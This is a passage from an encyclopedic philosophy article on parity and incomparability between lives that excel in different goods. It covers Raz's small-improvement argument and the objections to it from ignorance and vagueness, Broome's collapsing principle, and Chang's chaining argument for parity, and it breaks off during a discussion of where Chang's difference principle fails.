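# Parity and Incomparability Between Lives That Excel in Different Goods

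## How two lives can be compared, and how a comparison can fail

Parity and incomparability are ideas from value theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what makes things good and how they compare. Both concern pairs in which neither thing seems better, yet the two do not seem equally good. Many of the standard examples are lives or careers, since one life can excel in achievement and another in friendship, and nothing obvious determines how much of one makes up for having less of the other. The modern debate took shape in the 1980s, when the philosophers Derek Parfit and Joseph Raz each described pairs of this kind. Ruth Chang later argued that some of these pairs stand in a relation that earlier writers had missed, which she named parity.

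Much of the interest in incomparability comes from its implications for choice. On a widely held view, nothing can justify picking one life over another if no comparison of them holds in the respect that matters. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, concludes that if such pairs are common, people make most of their choices without the guidance of reason. Some philosophers reject this view and require only that the option a person picks be no worse than any other, which is true of either of two incomparable lives.

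### What is good for the person who lives it

A life can be admirable or useful to others and still go badly for the person living it. Philosophers use "well-being" for how well a life goes for that person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the phrase "good for" to distinguish this notion. Giving money to a charity may be morally good, and good for those who receive it, but whether it is also good for the giver is a separate question. A prudential good is something that makes a life go better for the person living it, such as enjoyment, achievement or friendship.

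Philosophers disagree about what counts as a prudential good. Hedonists count only pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, and often add that the wants must be informed, or that wants about the shape of a whole life count for more. Objective list theorists name several goods, perhaps including knowledge and friendship, that are not merely pleasure or satisfied desire.

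Two invented lives will help keep the later distinctions clear. Marta is an astronomer who spends forty years mapping faint stars, makes two discoveries her field still relies on, lives alone and rarely sees her few friends. Idris pilots a ferry across an estuary, discovers nothing, brings up three children and has a table full of guests most Sundays. Both die at eighty after good health. A hedonist will ask how much Marta enjoyed her nights at the telescope. A desire theorist will ask whether each of them got the life they wanted. On an objective list theory that counts both achievement and friendship as goods, each life is rich in a good that the other mostly lacks.

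### Better in what respect

A stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Chang argues that "better" works the same way, and she calls the respect in which things are compared the covering consideration. Marta's life is better than Idris's in scientific achievement and worse in company. Chang (2013) notes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that two lives can be incomparable in happiness but comparable in accomplishment. Below, the covering consideration is how good a life is for the person who lives it, unless stated otherwise.

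Philosophers disagree about whether that is a single respect. T. M. Scanlon doubted in 1998 that any theory would explain what unites the different things that make a life go well, or how they compare, because too much depends on context. But people do make such comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being gives the example of someone who weighs a highly paid job far away against being near friends and family. A test in Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection she edited also suggests that different goods can be compared. To find out whether some consideration covers two goods, she compares an outstanding instance of one with a feeble instance of the other. A lifetime of close friendship plainly does more for a person than one mildly successful afternoon at work, so some consideration covers both friendship and achievement, even if nobody can say exactly how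 much weight it gives to each.

The content of that consideration still matters. Some philosophers treat "prudential value" as just a label for a group of goods that are already ranked, with accomplishment above pleasure. Chang replies that the ranking depends on a substantive picture of the good life, and that on a sybarite's picture pleasure comes first. If she is right, two people who disagree about Marta and Idris may be disagreeing about what the covering consideration is.

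### Better, worse and equally good

A single relation, "at least as good as", is enough to define the three familiar ones. For any two lives A and B there are four possibilities:

| Is A at least as good as B? | Is B at least as good as A? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A is better than B |
| No | Yes | A is worse than B |
| Yes | Yes | A and B are equally good |
| No | No | A and B are incommensurable |

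The trichotomy thesis is the claim that if two things are comparable at all, one of the first three rows describes them. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) says that the thesis is almost universally assumed. She attributes part of its appeal to the temptation to think that value works like length, where two sticks are either equally long or one is longer.

She thinks that the thesis needs an argument, and her reason is a small thought experiment. Imagine a "dichotomist" who recognises only better and worse. Faced with two identical bowls of ice cream, neither of them tastier, he concludes that their tastiness does not allow comparison. He seems to have overlooked a relation, namely equality. But if he can make that mistake, then the idea of comparability does not come with a fixed number of relations built in, and someone who stops at three might be making a mistake of the same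 kind. (This shows only that a fourth relation is not a contradiction in terms. It gives no reason yet to believe in one.)

Completeness is stronger than trichotomy. It requires that for every pair of lives, at least one be at least as good as the other, so that the last row of the table is always empty. Someone who thinks that Marta's life and Idris's are simply incomparable gives up completeness but can keep the trichotomy thesis, since the thesis applies only to comparable things. Someone who believes in a fourth relation gives up both. Some philosophers defend completeness as a matter of logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, one way to argue this is to claim that every comparative works like "at least as tall as", which must hold between any two things in at least one direction. If "at least as good as" works the same way, incommensurable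 lives are impossible.

Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A ranking can be transitive and still have gaps. Suppose one life counts as at least as good as another only when it contains at least as much achievement and at least as much friendship. This rule is transitive, but it leaves Marta and Idris unranked because each has more of one good and less of the other. The rule ranks too few lives to be a good theory of well-being, since even an enormous gain in friendship could never make up for a trifling loss in achievement, but it shows that a ranking with gaps is coherent.

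Transitivity also implies that if two lives are equally good, any improvement to one, however slight, makes it better than the other. Suppose that Marta's life and Idris's are equally good, and that adding one happy summer to Marta's would make it slightly better. The improved life is at least as good as her old one, which is at least as good as Idris's, so by transitivity the improved life is at least as good as Idris's. If Idris's life were also at least as good as the improved one, then by transitivity Marta's old life would be too, and the summer would have improved nothing. So the improved life is better than Idris's. The small-improvement argument, the usual argument for incommensurability, depends on this result.

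### Five ways to end without a winner

Suppose a judge asks which of the two lives was better for the person who lived it and does not pick either one. The judge does not call them equally good either.

The simplest explanation for a failed comparison is ignorance. Marta kept no diary, and nobody knows whether her solitary nights were joyful or merely dutiful. One life may still be better than the other, or the two may be exactly equal, but the judge lacks the facts to tell. Philosophers whom Chang calls epistemicists, including Donald Regan, explain hard comparisons in general this way. They hold that one item is better than, worse than or equal to the other, even when it is difficult or impossible to find out which.

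Even when the judge knows every fact, the comparison may be indeterminate, meaning that it is neither true nor false that a given relation holds. Vague words can produce this indeterminacy. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and an exact count of their hairs does not settle the matter. "A good life" may be vague in the same way. On one acceptable way of making the phrase precise, discoveries weigh heavily and Marta's life is better; on another, Idris's is better, and nothing in the meaning of the words favours either. Defenders of this account can still say that one of the three relations holds, while denying that there is a fact about which one. *How It All Relates*, a thesis on value relations, argues that ignorance and indeterminacy together explain all the hard cases, so nobody has reason to think that there are cases where none of the three relations holds.

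Incommensurability is a stronger claim. Here it is *false* that Marta's life is better, false that Idris's is, and false that they are equally good. Neither more research nor sharper language would help. The claim only denies these three relations, so it leaves open whether the lives stand in some other one.

On Chang's definition, two things are incomparable when it is false that any positive value relation holds between them. A positive relation describes how two things stand to each other ("better than", "as good as"), while a negative one describes only how they do not ("not worse than"). Incomparable lives are therefore always incommensurable, but incommensurable lives are incomparable only if no fourth relation, such as Chang's parity, holds between them. Two incomparable lives may still each be comparable with a third. Marta's and Idris's lives are both better than a short life of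 constant pain, whether or not they are comparable with each other.

Noncomparability is a different kind of failure, in which the covering consideration does not apply to the things being compared. The number four and the colour blue cannot be compared in taste, because neither is the kind of thing that has a taste. Similarly, Marta and Idris cannot be compared in their success as parents, because Marta had no children. Chang's example is Michelangelo, who never gave a musical performance, so "success in musical performance" does not apply to him. This is different from doing badly at it, as an ugly building does badly at beauty. The boundary is open to dispute, and Chang considers the objection that every description applies to everything, though often falsely. The dispute matters little here, because "good for the person who lives it" applies equally to Marta and Idris.

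A judge in any of these positions might hesitate in the same way, so hesitation alone is weak evidence for one diagnosis over another.

### Two words with several meanings

"Incommensurable" has no settled meaning. The Pythagoreans used the idea for the side and diagonal of a square, whose lengths are not in a ratio of whole numbers. Aristotle applied it to values without a common unit. Chang recommends keeping that meaning, on which two values are incommensurable when no scale with units measures both. This condition is weak, since Marta's life could be incommensurable with Idris's and still be clearly better, just not by any number of units. Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably. Isaiah Berlin used "incommensurable" for values that cannot be fully realised together, such as justice and mercy.

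From here on, this report follows the usage in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incommensurable values, which differs from both Chang's and Raz's. Two lives are *incommensurable* when neither is better and they are not equally good, and *incomparable* when no positive value relation holds between them. Chang's "incomparable" means nearly the same, but her definitions differ on indeterminate cases. Her 1997 essay includes them by requiring only that it be *not true* that any positive relation holds, while her later handbook chapter excludes them by requiring that it be *false*.

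### Several goods, or only one

Two lives can be ranked without a common unit of value, since people can place things first, second and third without saying by how much they differ. So even if achievement and friendship are separate goods, and neither reduces to the other or to some third thing, the lack of a common unit does not by itself explain why a comparison would fail.

Chang has a more direct argument against the inference. Her example concerns artists, but the argument also applies to lives. If a difference in the kind of good were enough to make a comparison fail, Marta's life would also be incommensurable with that of a third person, Petra, whose only good is one lukewarm friendship. Petra's good is a feeble version of Idris's. Yet Marta's life is obviously better than Petra's, so the difference in kind cannot be what makes the comparison with Idris fail. A pluralist might answer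 that comparisons fail only when both goods are present to a high degree. Chang suspects that this will be an ad hoc exception unless somebody explains why the feeble cases are different. Her argument does not rule out the more modest claim that failures of comparison tend to occur where goods differ, and most of the cases philosophers offer do involve different goods.

Ranking goods in the abstract would not settle how two lives compare. Chang supposes that happiness contributes more to well-being than the pleasures of eating do. Even so, the best meal of a woman's life may add more to her well-being than a birthday greeting from a distant acquaintance. Lives contain particular friendships and discoveries, and two goods that are incomparable as types can have instances that are easy to compare.

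Chang finds two gaps in the argument that any two lives can be compared if pleasure is all that matters. The argument is that Marta's life and Idris's each contain some amount of pleasure, and amounts always compare. The first gap is that more of a value is not always better in respect of that value, since a person can be too friendly. This has less force against a hedonist, who has no obvious reason to call a life worse for containing more pleasure. The second gap comes from John Stuart Mill, who held that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. Lying in the sun gives a slow, wallowing pleasure, and long-awaited good news gives a sharp one. If such differences count, two lives could in principle be incomparable even though pleasure is the only good in either.

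Critics have long replied that Mill's appeal to quality tacitly brings in a second good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being observes that if nobility makes a pleasure more valuable, as Mill says, it is hard to see why nobility should not count as a good in its own right. A hedonist can avoid the dispute by going back to Jeremy Bentham, for whom the value of a pleasure depended mainly on its intensity and duration. With a fixed rule for combining those two quantities into one total, any two lives can be ranked as better, worse or equal. But then even a faint pleasure, if it lasts long enough, will outweigh any human life.

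## The lawyer, the clarinettist and the small-improvement argument

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz describes a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist and can see no reason to call one career better. Raz tests whether the careers are equally good by slightly improving one of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the case, if they were equally good, a slightly better version of the legal career would be better than the musical one, and this judgment seems wrong. An extra week of holiday at the law firm, for example, would not usually settle the choice. Raz concludes that the two careers are incommensurable.

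Raz compares careers, but the test works the same way for lives. Suppose the person will lead one of two lives, which differ only in the career and what comes with it. Below, "the legal career" and "the musical career" stand for these two lives, and the question is how good each would be for the person.

### The argument step by step

Chang gave the small-improvement argument its name and a general form that fits any two things. Applied to Raz's case, it has three premises:

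1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
2. The improved legal career is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is not better than the musical career.

The conclusion is that the legal career is not better than the musical career, not worse than it, and not equally good. Premise 1 covers the first two parts, so only equality remains to be ruled out. Suppose the two careers are equally good. Given transitivity, any improvement to one of two equally good lives makes it better than the other, as Marta's happy summer illustrated. By premise 2, the improved legal career is better than the original, so it would also be better than the musical career. This contradicts premise 3, so the two careers are not equally good.

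The derivation needs only transitivity and the usual definition of "better". Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, think the conclusion is false but accept that it follows from the premises on these two assumptions. A critic therefore has to give up a premise or transitivity.

Inferring from this conclusion that the careers are incomparable also requires the trichotomy thesis. Chang rejects that thesis and uses a comparison of Mozart with Michelangelo to argue that some incommensurable things are still comparable.

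### From preferences to values

The argument began as one about preferences. The statistician Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Ronald de Sousa gave another in 1974, aimed at the completeness axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Completeness requires a rational person faced with any two options either to prefer one or to be indifferent between them. Someone might prefer neither a legal job nor a career as a clarinettist to the other, prefer a better-paid legal job to the original one, and still not prefer the better-paid legal job to the clarinet. This person is not indifferent between the original job and the clarinet in the theory's sense, because if they were, they would prefer the better-paid job to the clarinet.

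Raz moved the argument from attitudes to judgments about value. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to the strength of moral requirements, and Parfit used a version with two poets and a novelist to argue for a relation he first called rough equality.

The premises are harder to establish about value than about preference. People can usually report which of two jobs they prefer, but they can be wrong about which would be better for them. In a version published in 1998, Chang adds ten dollars to the clarinettist's salary, asks whether anyone is compelled to judge that the improved musical career is now better than the legal one, and answers that it seems rational to resist. But it can be rational to resist a true judgment. A teacher who has not yet marked the exams may rationally decline to judge that Ann did better than Bob, even though she did. Premise 3 requires that the improved career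 *not be* better, and this does not follow from its being rational to withhold judgment.

### What supports the premises

Premise 2 looks like the safest of the three, but it depends on choosing the right improvement. Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner objected to an example in which the lawyer's salary rises by $1,000. They suggested that the rise may make the job better as a legal career without making it better as a career, so that the covering consideration changes partway through the argument. Chang answers by comparing two legal careers, one in public interest law and one in corporate law. A pay rise certainly makes the public interest lawyer's career a better legal career, but not necessarily a better one than the corporate lawyer's.

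The size of the improvement matters too. Ten dollars spread over a forty-year career may not make a life any better, in which case premise 2 is false. Ten million dollars would surely improve the life, but it might also settle the choice, which would make premise 3 false. The argument needs an improvement between these two, and an extra happy week in an otherwise unchanged life is a fair candidate. Few people would deny that the week makes the life slightly better or claim that it decides between the law and the clarinet.

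Premises 1 and 3 draw on the same evidence. The usual reason for accepting premise 1 is that the two careers are good in different ways and nothing fixes how much of one good makes up for the lack of another. The philosopher Hans Kamp gave a similar example in 1975. Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at solving mathematical problems, and ordinary usage treats both traits as signs of cleverness without any rule for weighing them. Dorr and colleagues point out that some philosophers infer directly from such cases that none of the three relations holds. The small-improvement argument uses the lack of a rule only to show that neither career is better. It uses the derivation to rule out equality, which is the verdict that sounds least objectionable when two things are good in different ways.

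The missing rule also supports premise 3, because the improved legal career relates to the musical career almost exactly as the original did. So a critic who explains away the impression behind premise 1 has usually explained away the one behind premise 3 too.

### One career is better and nobody can tell which

One such explanation is ignorance. Donald Regan raised it against Raz in 1989, and Christopher Gowans raised it against Sinnott-Armstrong in 1994. If the legal career is slightly better or slightly worse than the musical one, premise 1 is false. If the two are exactly equal, premise 3 is false, because the extra week does make one career better than the other. Someone who does not know which of these is the case may well find both premises plausible. There is also much that Raz's chooser cannot know, such as whether she would tire of contracts or injure a finger.

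Chang thinks this objection is powerful, and she first answers it with a case that seems to leave no room for ignorance. A person tastes a cup of pungent Sumatra coffee and a cup of fragrant jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of jasmine would taste better to her than the first, but not better than the coffee. All three premises seem true, and she is the authority on what tastes better *to her*. Jeff McMahan suggested that her memory of the coffee might fade by the time she sips the tea, as he reported had happened to him with whiskies. Chang replaces the drinks with two dresses that a person can see side by side.

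An epistemicist can accept Chang's argument about the drinks but still hold that we are ignorant of how the careers compare, because people have no special authority on how good a life would be for them over forty years. Chang's second answer is the case of a philosophy department that has to decide which of two candidates, Aye and Bea, has shown more philosophical talent in her writing. The committee reads everything, consults widely, argues carefully and concludes that neither has shown more. Chang holds that the members have positive evidence that neither candidate is better, rather than being uncertain which is. An epistemicist must say that they are mistaken and explain why such careful people keep making the same mistake.

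This answer is less convincing than the first. An epistemicist could say that the members have looked hard for a winner, failed to find one and mistaken their failure for a discovery about the candidates. Chang replies that having positive evidence is different from merely lacking evidence. That is true in principle, but a committee at the end of a long search probably could not tell the two apart. She claims only that its judgment has *some* warrant.

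Chang also has a version of the argument that does not depend on judging any particular pair. If only the lawyer's salary varies, the legal career is better than the musical one when the salary is high enough and worse when it is low enough. Chang assumes that no single dollar can turn a career that is worse than the musical one into a career that is better than it. There must then be a salary, say $60,000, at which the legal career is neither better nor worse. The two careers cannot be equal at that salary, because then fifty cents less would make the legal career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, and a single dollar would turn a worse career into a better one. So at $60,000 the legal career is not better than the musical one, worse than it or equal to it.

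An epistemicist could reject the assumption and insist that some particular dollar does make the difference, though nobody knows which. This position is consistent, but it commits the epistemicist to a salary, exact to the cent, that would compensate this person for a life without the clarinet.

### Transitivity or completeness

Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza have argued that the two main premises of the preference version conflict, so the reasons for accepting each do not add up to a reason for accepting both. Suppose a woman calls the two careers equally good and still has no preference after hearing about the extra week. Her reaction supports premise 3, but it is also some evidence that equality, as she understands it, can persist after a small improvement to one career. The derivation assumes that it cannot. If her reaction is trustworthy, it casts doubt on the derivation, and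 if it is not, premise 3 loses part of its support. Erik Carlson replied that the conflict disappears if one of the premises is modified.

A related objection starts from the fact that the argument assumes transitivity to conclude that completeness fails. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* points out that the same three premises can be used with completeness to conclude that transitivity fails. If any two careers must be better, worse or equal, then the legal and musical careers are equally good by premise 1, and the musical career is at least as good as the improved legal career by premise 3. Transitivity would then make the original legal career at least as good as the improved one, but the improved one is better. The premises therefore show only that transitivity and completeness cannot both be true, and anyone who uses them against completeness needs a separate reason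 to prefer transitivity.

Most philosophers think they have a reason to accept that "better than" is transitive, though Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued that it is not always so. A person who says that the soup is better than the salad and the salad better than the dessert, but that the soup is not better than the dessert, seems to contradict herself. People can have this reaction without knowing anything about food, or even what the adjective means. Samuel Wheeler noted in 1972 that if John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, anyone can tell that John is glofer than Fred. If such reactions to ordinary speech support transitivity, then similar reactions should support completeness too, provided that people have them.

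### Whether "better" is complete by its meaning

Dorr and colleagues defend a principle they call Comparability, which applies to every adjective F that has a comparative form. It holds that if two things are each at least as F as themselves, then one of them is at least as F as the other. The condition excludes cases such as comparing the heights of the square root of two and the Eiffel Tower, since a number is not even as tall as itself. The careers of lawyer and clarinettist are each as good for the person as themselves, so the principle implies that one is at least as good for the person as the other.

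Their main evidence is a set of inferences that sound valid, such as "Anna's essay isn't as good as Ben's, so Ben's is better" and "Anna's essay is no better than Ben's, so Ben's is at least as good." If two essays could be incommensurable, each inference could have a true premise and a false conclusion, and speakers should hesitate over it. They don't, even though essays can be good in many different ways and are the sort of thing philosophers call incommensurable.

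A defender of incommensurability might say that speakers who compare two essays assume that the essays are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with sentences that normally reveal such assumptions. A listener could object to "Ryan's Ferrari might be in the garage" by saying that Ryan has no Ferrari, but would not object to "Anna's essay might be as good as Ben's" by saying that the two essays may not be comparable. The inferences also don't seem to be a by-product of politeness, in the way that "not happy" suggests "unhappy". A person can easily say that she is not happy but not unhappy either, whereas it sounds like a contradiction to say that she is no less happy than her brother but not at least as happy as him.

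If Comparability is right, then given transitivity, Raz's premises cannot all be true. Premise 2 is secure, so either premise 1 or premise 3 must be false. In a note, Dorr and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the evidence. "It is not the case that Anna's essay is as good as Ben's, so Ben's is better" sounds less obviously valid than the short version with "isn't as good". They suggest that the long form can express a refusal to assert that Anna's essay is as good, rather than a claim that this is false. A defender of incommensurability can instead take the contrast as a sign that the everyday "isn't as good" conveys more than a bare denial.

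It is also unclear how much a fact about the word "better" would settle. Logicians call one claim "at least as strong as" another when the first entails the second, and many pairs of claims are unranked in that sense. Dorr and colleagues reply that this is a technical use and not a genuine comparative. But a philosopher could likewise define a technical relation between lives, perhaps in terms of which life a person has most reason to want, and ask whether it leaves some lives unranked. The philosopher would have to admit that this relation is not what people ordinarily mean by "better". Dorr and colleagues would presumably still reject this approach, since they hold that such logical disputes can be substantive. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl use Comparability to derive controversial conclusions about preference and choice, and grant that readers who find these unacceptable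 may treat them as further arguments against Comparability.

They also need to explain why Raz's case seems so convincing if one of its premises is false. They say the apparent gaps in "better" are borderline cases, like those of every vague word.

### Borderline premises

Several philosophers, including Ryan Wasserman and Gustafsson, have argued that the small-improvement argument cannot exclude this explanation. On a common theory of vagueness, a vague word has many acceptable sharpenings, which are ways of making it fully precise. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise indeterminate. Suppose that each sharpening of "good for the person who lives it" fixes how much music is worth against money, security and the rest. On every sharpening one of the three familiar relations holds, but different sharpenings give different relations.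 Premise 2 is true on all of them. The other two premises come out as follows:

| On a sharpening where... | Premise 1 | Premise 3 |
|---|---|---|
| the legal career is better | False | False |
| the two careers are exactly equal | True | False |
| the musical career is better, by less than the improvement adds | False | False |
| the musical career is better, by at least as much as the improvement adds | False | True |

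Each premise is true on some sharpenings and false on others, so each is indeterminate. But no sharpening makes both true, so their conjunction is determinately false. Someone who considers the premises separately will find no clear reason to reject either, and will not notice that they cannot both be true.

The defender might restate the premises so that they are clearly true: neither career is *determinately* better than the other, and the improved legal career is not determinately better than the musical one. But then the argument shows only that the careers are not determinately equal. One of the three relations may still hold, with no fact about which. Chang, who returns to the argument in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, accepts that it is consistent with vagueness when taken alone and so needs outside support.

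This objection applies equally to the version with the varying salary. On every sharpening, the two careers are exactly equal at some salary, and a one-dollar raise from just below that salary to just above it turns a worse career into a better one. The assumption that no one-dollar raise does this is therefore false on every sharpening. It seems true because no *particular* raise does it on all of them.

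### Broome's collapsing principle

John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness rules out incommensurability. His argument depends on what he calls the collapsing principle, which holds that for any adjective F, if it is false that y is more F than x, and it is not false that x is more F than y, then x is more F than y. The principle has some appeal, since if y has definitely not won a contest and x still might have, x seems to be winning.

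In the lawyer's case, suppose Raz is right that, for a middle range of salaries, it is false that the legal career is better and false that the musical career is better. As the salary rises, the legal career eventually becomes better. Since "better" is vague, this should not happen at an exact dollar, so there should be a higher range of salaries where it is indeterminate whether the legal career is better. In that range it is still false that the musical career is better, because the lawyer earns more than she did when this was already false. But it is not false that the legal career is better, so the collapsing principle implies that it is better. This contradicts the supposition that it was indeterminate.

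Any stretch of incommensurability must therefore have perfectly sharp edges. Broome thinks it more plausible that there is no such stretch and that the middle salaries are all borderline cases. For those salaries, neither the claim that the legal career is better nor the claim that the musical career is better is false, so the principle does not apply and no contradiction follows.

The collapsing principle faces several counterexamples, including one from Dorr and colleagues, who agree with Broome that there is no incommensurability. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown on to a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. It is false that the original bronze is heavier than the statue, but not false that the statue is heavier, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier. It is also false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze and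 the crown together, but not false that the two together are heavier, so the principle implies that they are heavier. But if the statue is heavier than the original bronze and lighter than the bronze with the crown, then some but not all of the crown belongs to the statue, which is certainly false.

Carlson gives a case about goodness, adapted from Gustafsson. Two cavaliers are alike in every relevant way except that one is definitely bald and the other is borderline bald, and a good cavalier must not be bald. The bald one is definitely not the better cavalier, but the other might be. The principle implies that the other is better, even though his only possible advantage is not being bald, and it is indeterminate whether he is bald. Some philosophers have defended the principle or revised versions of it, but few would now rest a case against incommensurability on it alone.

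Chang doubts Broome's argument for a different reason. The argument depends on a series of careers in which each is slightly better than the last, and she argues that some careers do not form one. A large enough salary brings membership of a wealthy class, which is a new good rather than more of the old one, and more of a good can also upset the balance of a life and make it worse. This objection limits Broome's argument but does not defeat it, because some pairs of careers do allow such a series. Chang's own argument from varying salaries also depends on one, so Broome's argument applies wherever hers does.

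Without the collapsing principle, Broome's proof fails, but vagueness could still explain the example. Some supporters of this explanation argue from simplicity instead. They say everyone already accepts that evaluative words can be vague, so if vagueness explains the case of the lawyer and the clarinettist, there is no need to posit a further kind of gap in value.

### Chang's reply to vagueness

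Chang has two arguments that hard cases are not borderline cases. The first appeals to how they strike people. Anyone willing to call a man with thinning hair bald is about equally willing to call him not bald. In hard cases, she thinks, it seems that neither career is better, and it does not also seem that one of them is. She admits that the force of this argument may not be entirely clear, and someone who thinks hard cases are vague will report a different impression.

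Her second argument is about settling cases by decree. Suppose Jack and Jill each sort items into two piles, according to whether a description fits. They know all the relevant facts, and nothing depends on the outcome. Jack may toss a coin to place a borderline bald man. If Jill puts the same man in the other pile, they do not really disagree, and there is nothing more to find out about his baldness. Now suppose they are given the lawyer and the clarinettist, and the description is "the first career is better". If Jack tosses a coin and Jill disagrees, she can still ask whether he is right and offer reasons. The question is still open, and Chang calls what is left unresolved *resolutional remainder*. Borderline cases leave none, so she concludes that hard cases are not borderline cases.

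One reply is that the remainder comes from the stakes. People feel uneasy about tossing a coin over a career, and the unease makes them think the question is still open. Chang answers that the remainder is not a feeling. A primary school teacher might have to say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. The matter is trivial, and she may be perfectly content after picking one arbitrarily, but she has not settled which painting is more beautiful.

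Another reply is that evaluative words have their own kind of vagueness, in which borderline cases always leave room for argument. People can reason about whether friendship matters more than achievement to how well a life goes, so it would be unsurprising if a coin flip could not settle the question. Chang responds that this departs from vagueness as philosophers have so far understood it, and that the new account would have to explain why some borderline cases can be settled by decree and others cannot. Her response identifies something the account must explain, but does not show that it cannot be explained. Still, the difference she describes seems real, since choosing a cut-off for "bald" is a different sort of activity from choosing how much friendship should count in a human life.

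But an epistemicist would also predict that the question stays open. If one career is better and nobody knows which, tossing a coin won't settle it. Wasserman raised a similar objection, and Chang replies that she claims only that it remains open *which* relation holds, without assuming that it is one of the familiar three. That is fair, but it means that resolutional remainder is evidence against vagueness and not against ignorance. Her best case against ignorance is the coffee and the tea, where the drinker knows all there is to know about what she is tasting, but the remainder is faintest in that case. If neither drink tastes better to her and she declares on a whim that the coffee is better, it is hard to say what question is left for her to investigate.

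So the argument answers one objection best in matters of taste and the other best in matters of judgment, such as careers. A single case that clearly resisted both objections would be better evidence than either kind of case. The finger paintings may come closest, since the teacher can see both paintings in full and the question still seems open after she has picked one. But people are less obviously authorities on beauty than on what tastes good to them.

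The argument retains some force even for those who accept neither of Chang's replies. If a life in the law and a life in music were exactly equally good, one extra happy week in either would settle the choice between them. Most people who call such lives "about equal" would not accept that, so they must mean something other than exact equality. They may mean that neither life is determinately better, that nobody can tell which is better, or that the lives are incommensurable, and the small-improvement argument alone cannot show which.

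## Mozart, Michelangelo and the case for parity

If the small-improvement argument survives the objections from ignorance and vagueness, the legal and musical careers are incommensurable. Raz concludes from this that they are incomparable. Chang objects that the argument rules out only three relations (better, worse and equally good), and that incomparability follows only given the trichotomy thesis, which Raz takes for granted.

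A defender of Raz could make the thesis true by definition, by using "incomparable" to mean "neither better nor worse nor equally good". But the dichotomist could defend his view of the two bowls of ice cream in the same way, and he would still have missed that the bowls can be compared. Chang suggests that comparable things have some evaluative difference between them, even if its size is zero, as with the two bowls, while incomparable things have no evaluative difference, not even a zero one. On this account, it is still an open question whether the lawyer and the clarinettist are comparable, and Chang needs a second argument, which she calls the chaining argument, to answer it.

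### From Talentlessi up to Michelangelo

Her example compares Mozart and Michelangelo, with creativity as the covering consideration. She assumes that the small-improvement argument applies to them, so neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. She then imagines a sculptor exactly like Michelangelo except slightly worse in one respect that matters to creativity. A third sculptor is slightly worse than the second in the same way, and so on down to Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor.

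Mozart and Talentlessi are easy to compare because Mozart is plainly more creative. Chang calls an exceptionally fine instance of a value *notable* and an exceptionally poor one *nominal*. She holds that people can almost always compare a notable instance of one value with a nominal instance of another, and that the notable one is better. Marta's discoveries and Petra's lukewarm friendship were such a pair, and the comparison of Mozart with Talentlessi gives the chain a secure starting point.

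To work back up the series from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, Chang uses her Small Unidimensional Difference Principle. Under this principle, if two things are good in very different ways but comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable. Talentlessi is comparable with Mozart, and the next sculptor up is only slightly better than Talentlessi in one respect, so he is comparable with Mozart too. The same reasoning applies to each sculptor after him, including Michelangelo. By assumption, though, Michelangelo is not more creative than Mozart, less creative or equally creative. Some fourth relation must therefore hold between them, which Chang calls parity.

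Chang's argument does not assume that comparability is transitive. If it did, it would need only one step, since Mozart and Michelangelo are both comparable with Talentlessi. Few incomparabilists would accept this inference, because two incomparable lives can both be better than a short life of constant pain. Chang also does not assume that each sculptor is less creative overall than the one above him, because having less of some quality might occasionally improve the whole.

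### The same chain on two lives

Marta's life, rich in achievement, and Idris's, rich in friendship, can stand in for Michelangelo and Mozart. We assume that the two lives are incommensurable, then reduce only Marta's achievement. Her solitude, health, enjoyment and length of life stay the same, as does Idris's life.

| Life | What Marta achieves in forty years | Compared with Idris's life |
|---|---|---|
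| A | Two discoveries her field still relies on | Incommensurable, by assumption |
| B | The same two, but her field abandons the second after her death | |
| C | One lasting discovery | |
| D | One lasting discovery, which a rival makes in the same week | |
| E | No discovery, but a star catalogue that colleagues use for decades | |
| F | A star catalogue that colleagues use for two years | |
| G | One corrected position for one faint star | Idris's life is better |

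The argument runs from the bottom of the table to the top:

1. Idris's life is better than life G, so the two are comparable.
2. Life F differs from G only slightly, and only in achievement. By the difference principle, F is comparable with Idris's life.
3. The same reasoning carries comparability from F to E, from E to D, from D to C, from C to B, and from B to A.
4. Life A is Marta's actual life, so Marta's life and Idris's are comparable.
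5. Neither life is better and they are not equally good, so a fourth relation holds between them.

Anyone who finds one of these steps too large can insert more lives between the rows. The principle only rules out a point in the series where the lives stop being comparable. Small changes can still alter *which* relation holds. Idris's life is better than G and not better than A, so somewhere along the series it stops being better.

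### Where the principle fails

Chang accepts that the principle does not hold everywhere. Many economists from the 1930s onwards believed that nobody could weigh one person's well-being against another's. On their view, one state of affairs is better than another if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off, and two states are incomparable if each is better for someone. If you have 10 units of well-being and I have 9 in the first state, and you have 9 and I have 10 in the second, the states are incomparable. Raising your well-being in the second state from 9 to 10 makes that state better than the first, so a change of one unit can determine whether two states are comparable.

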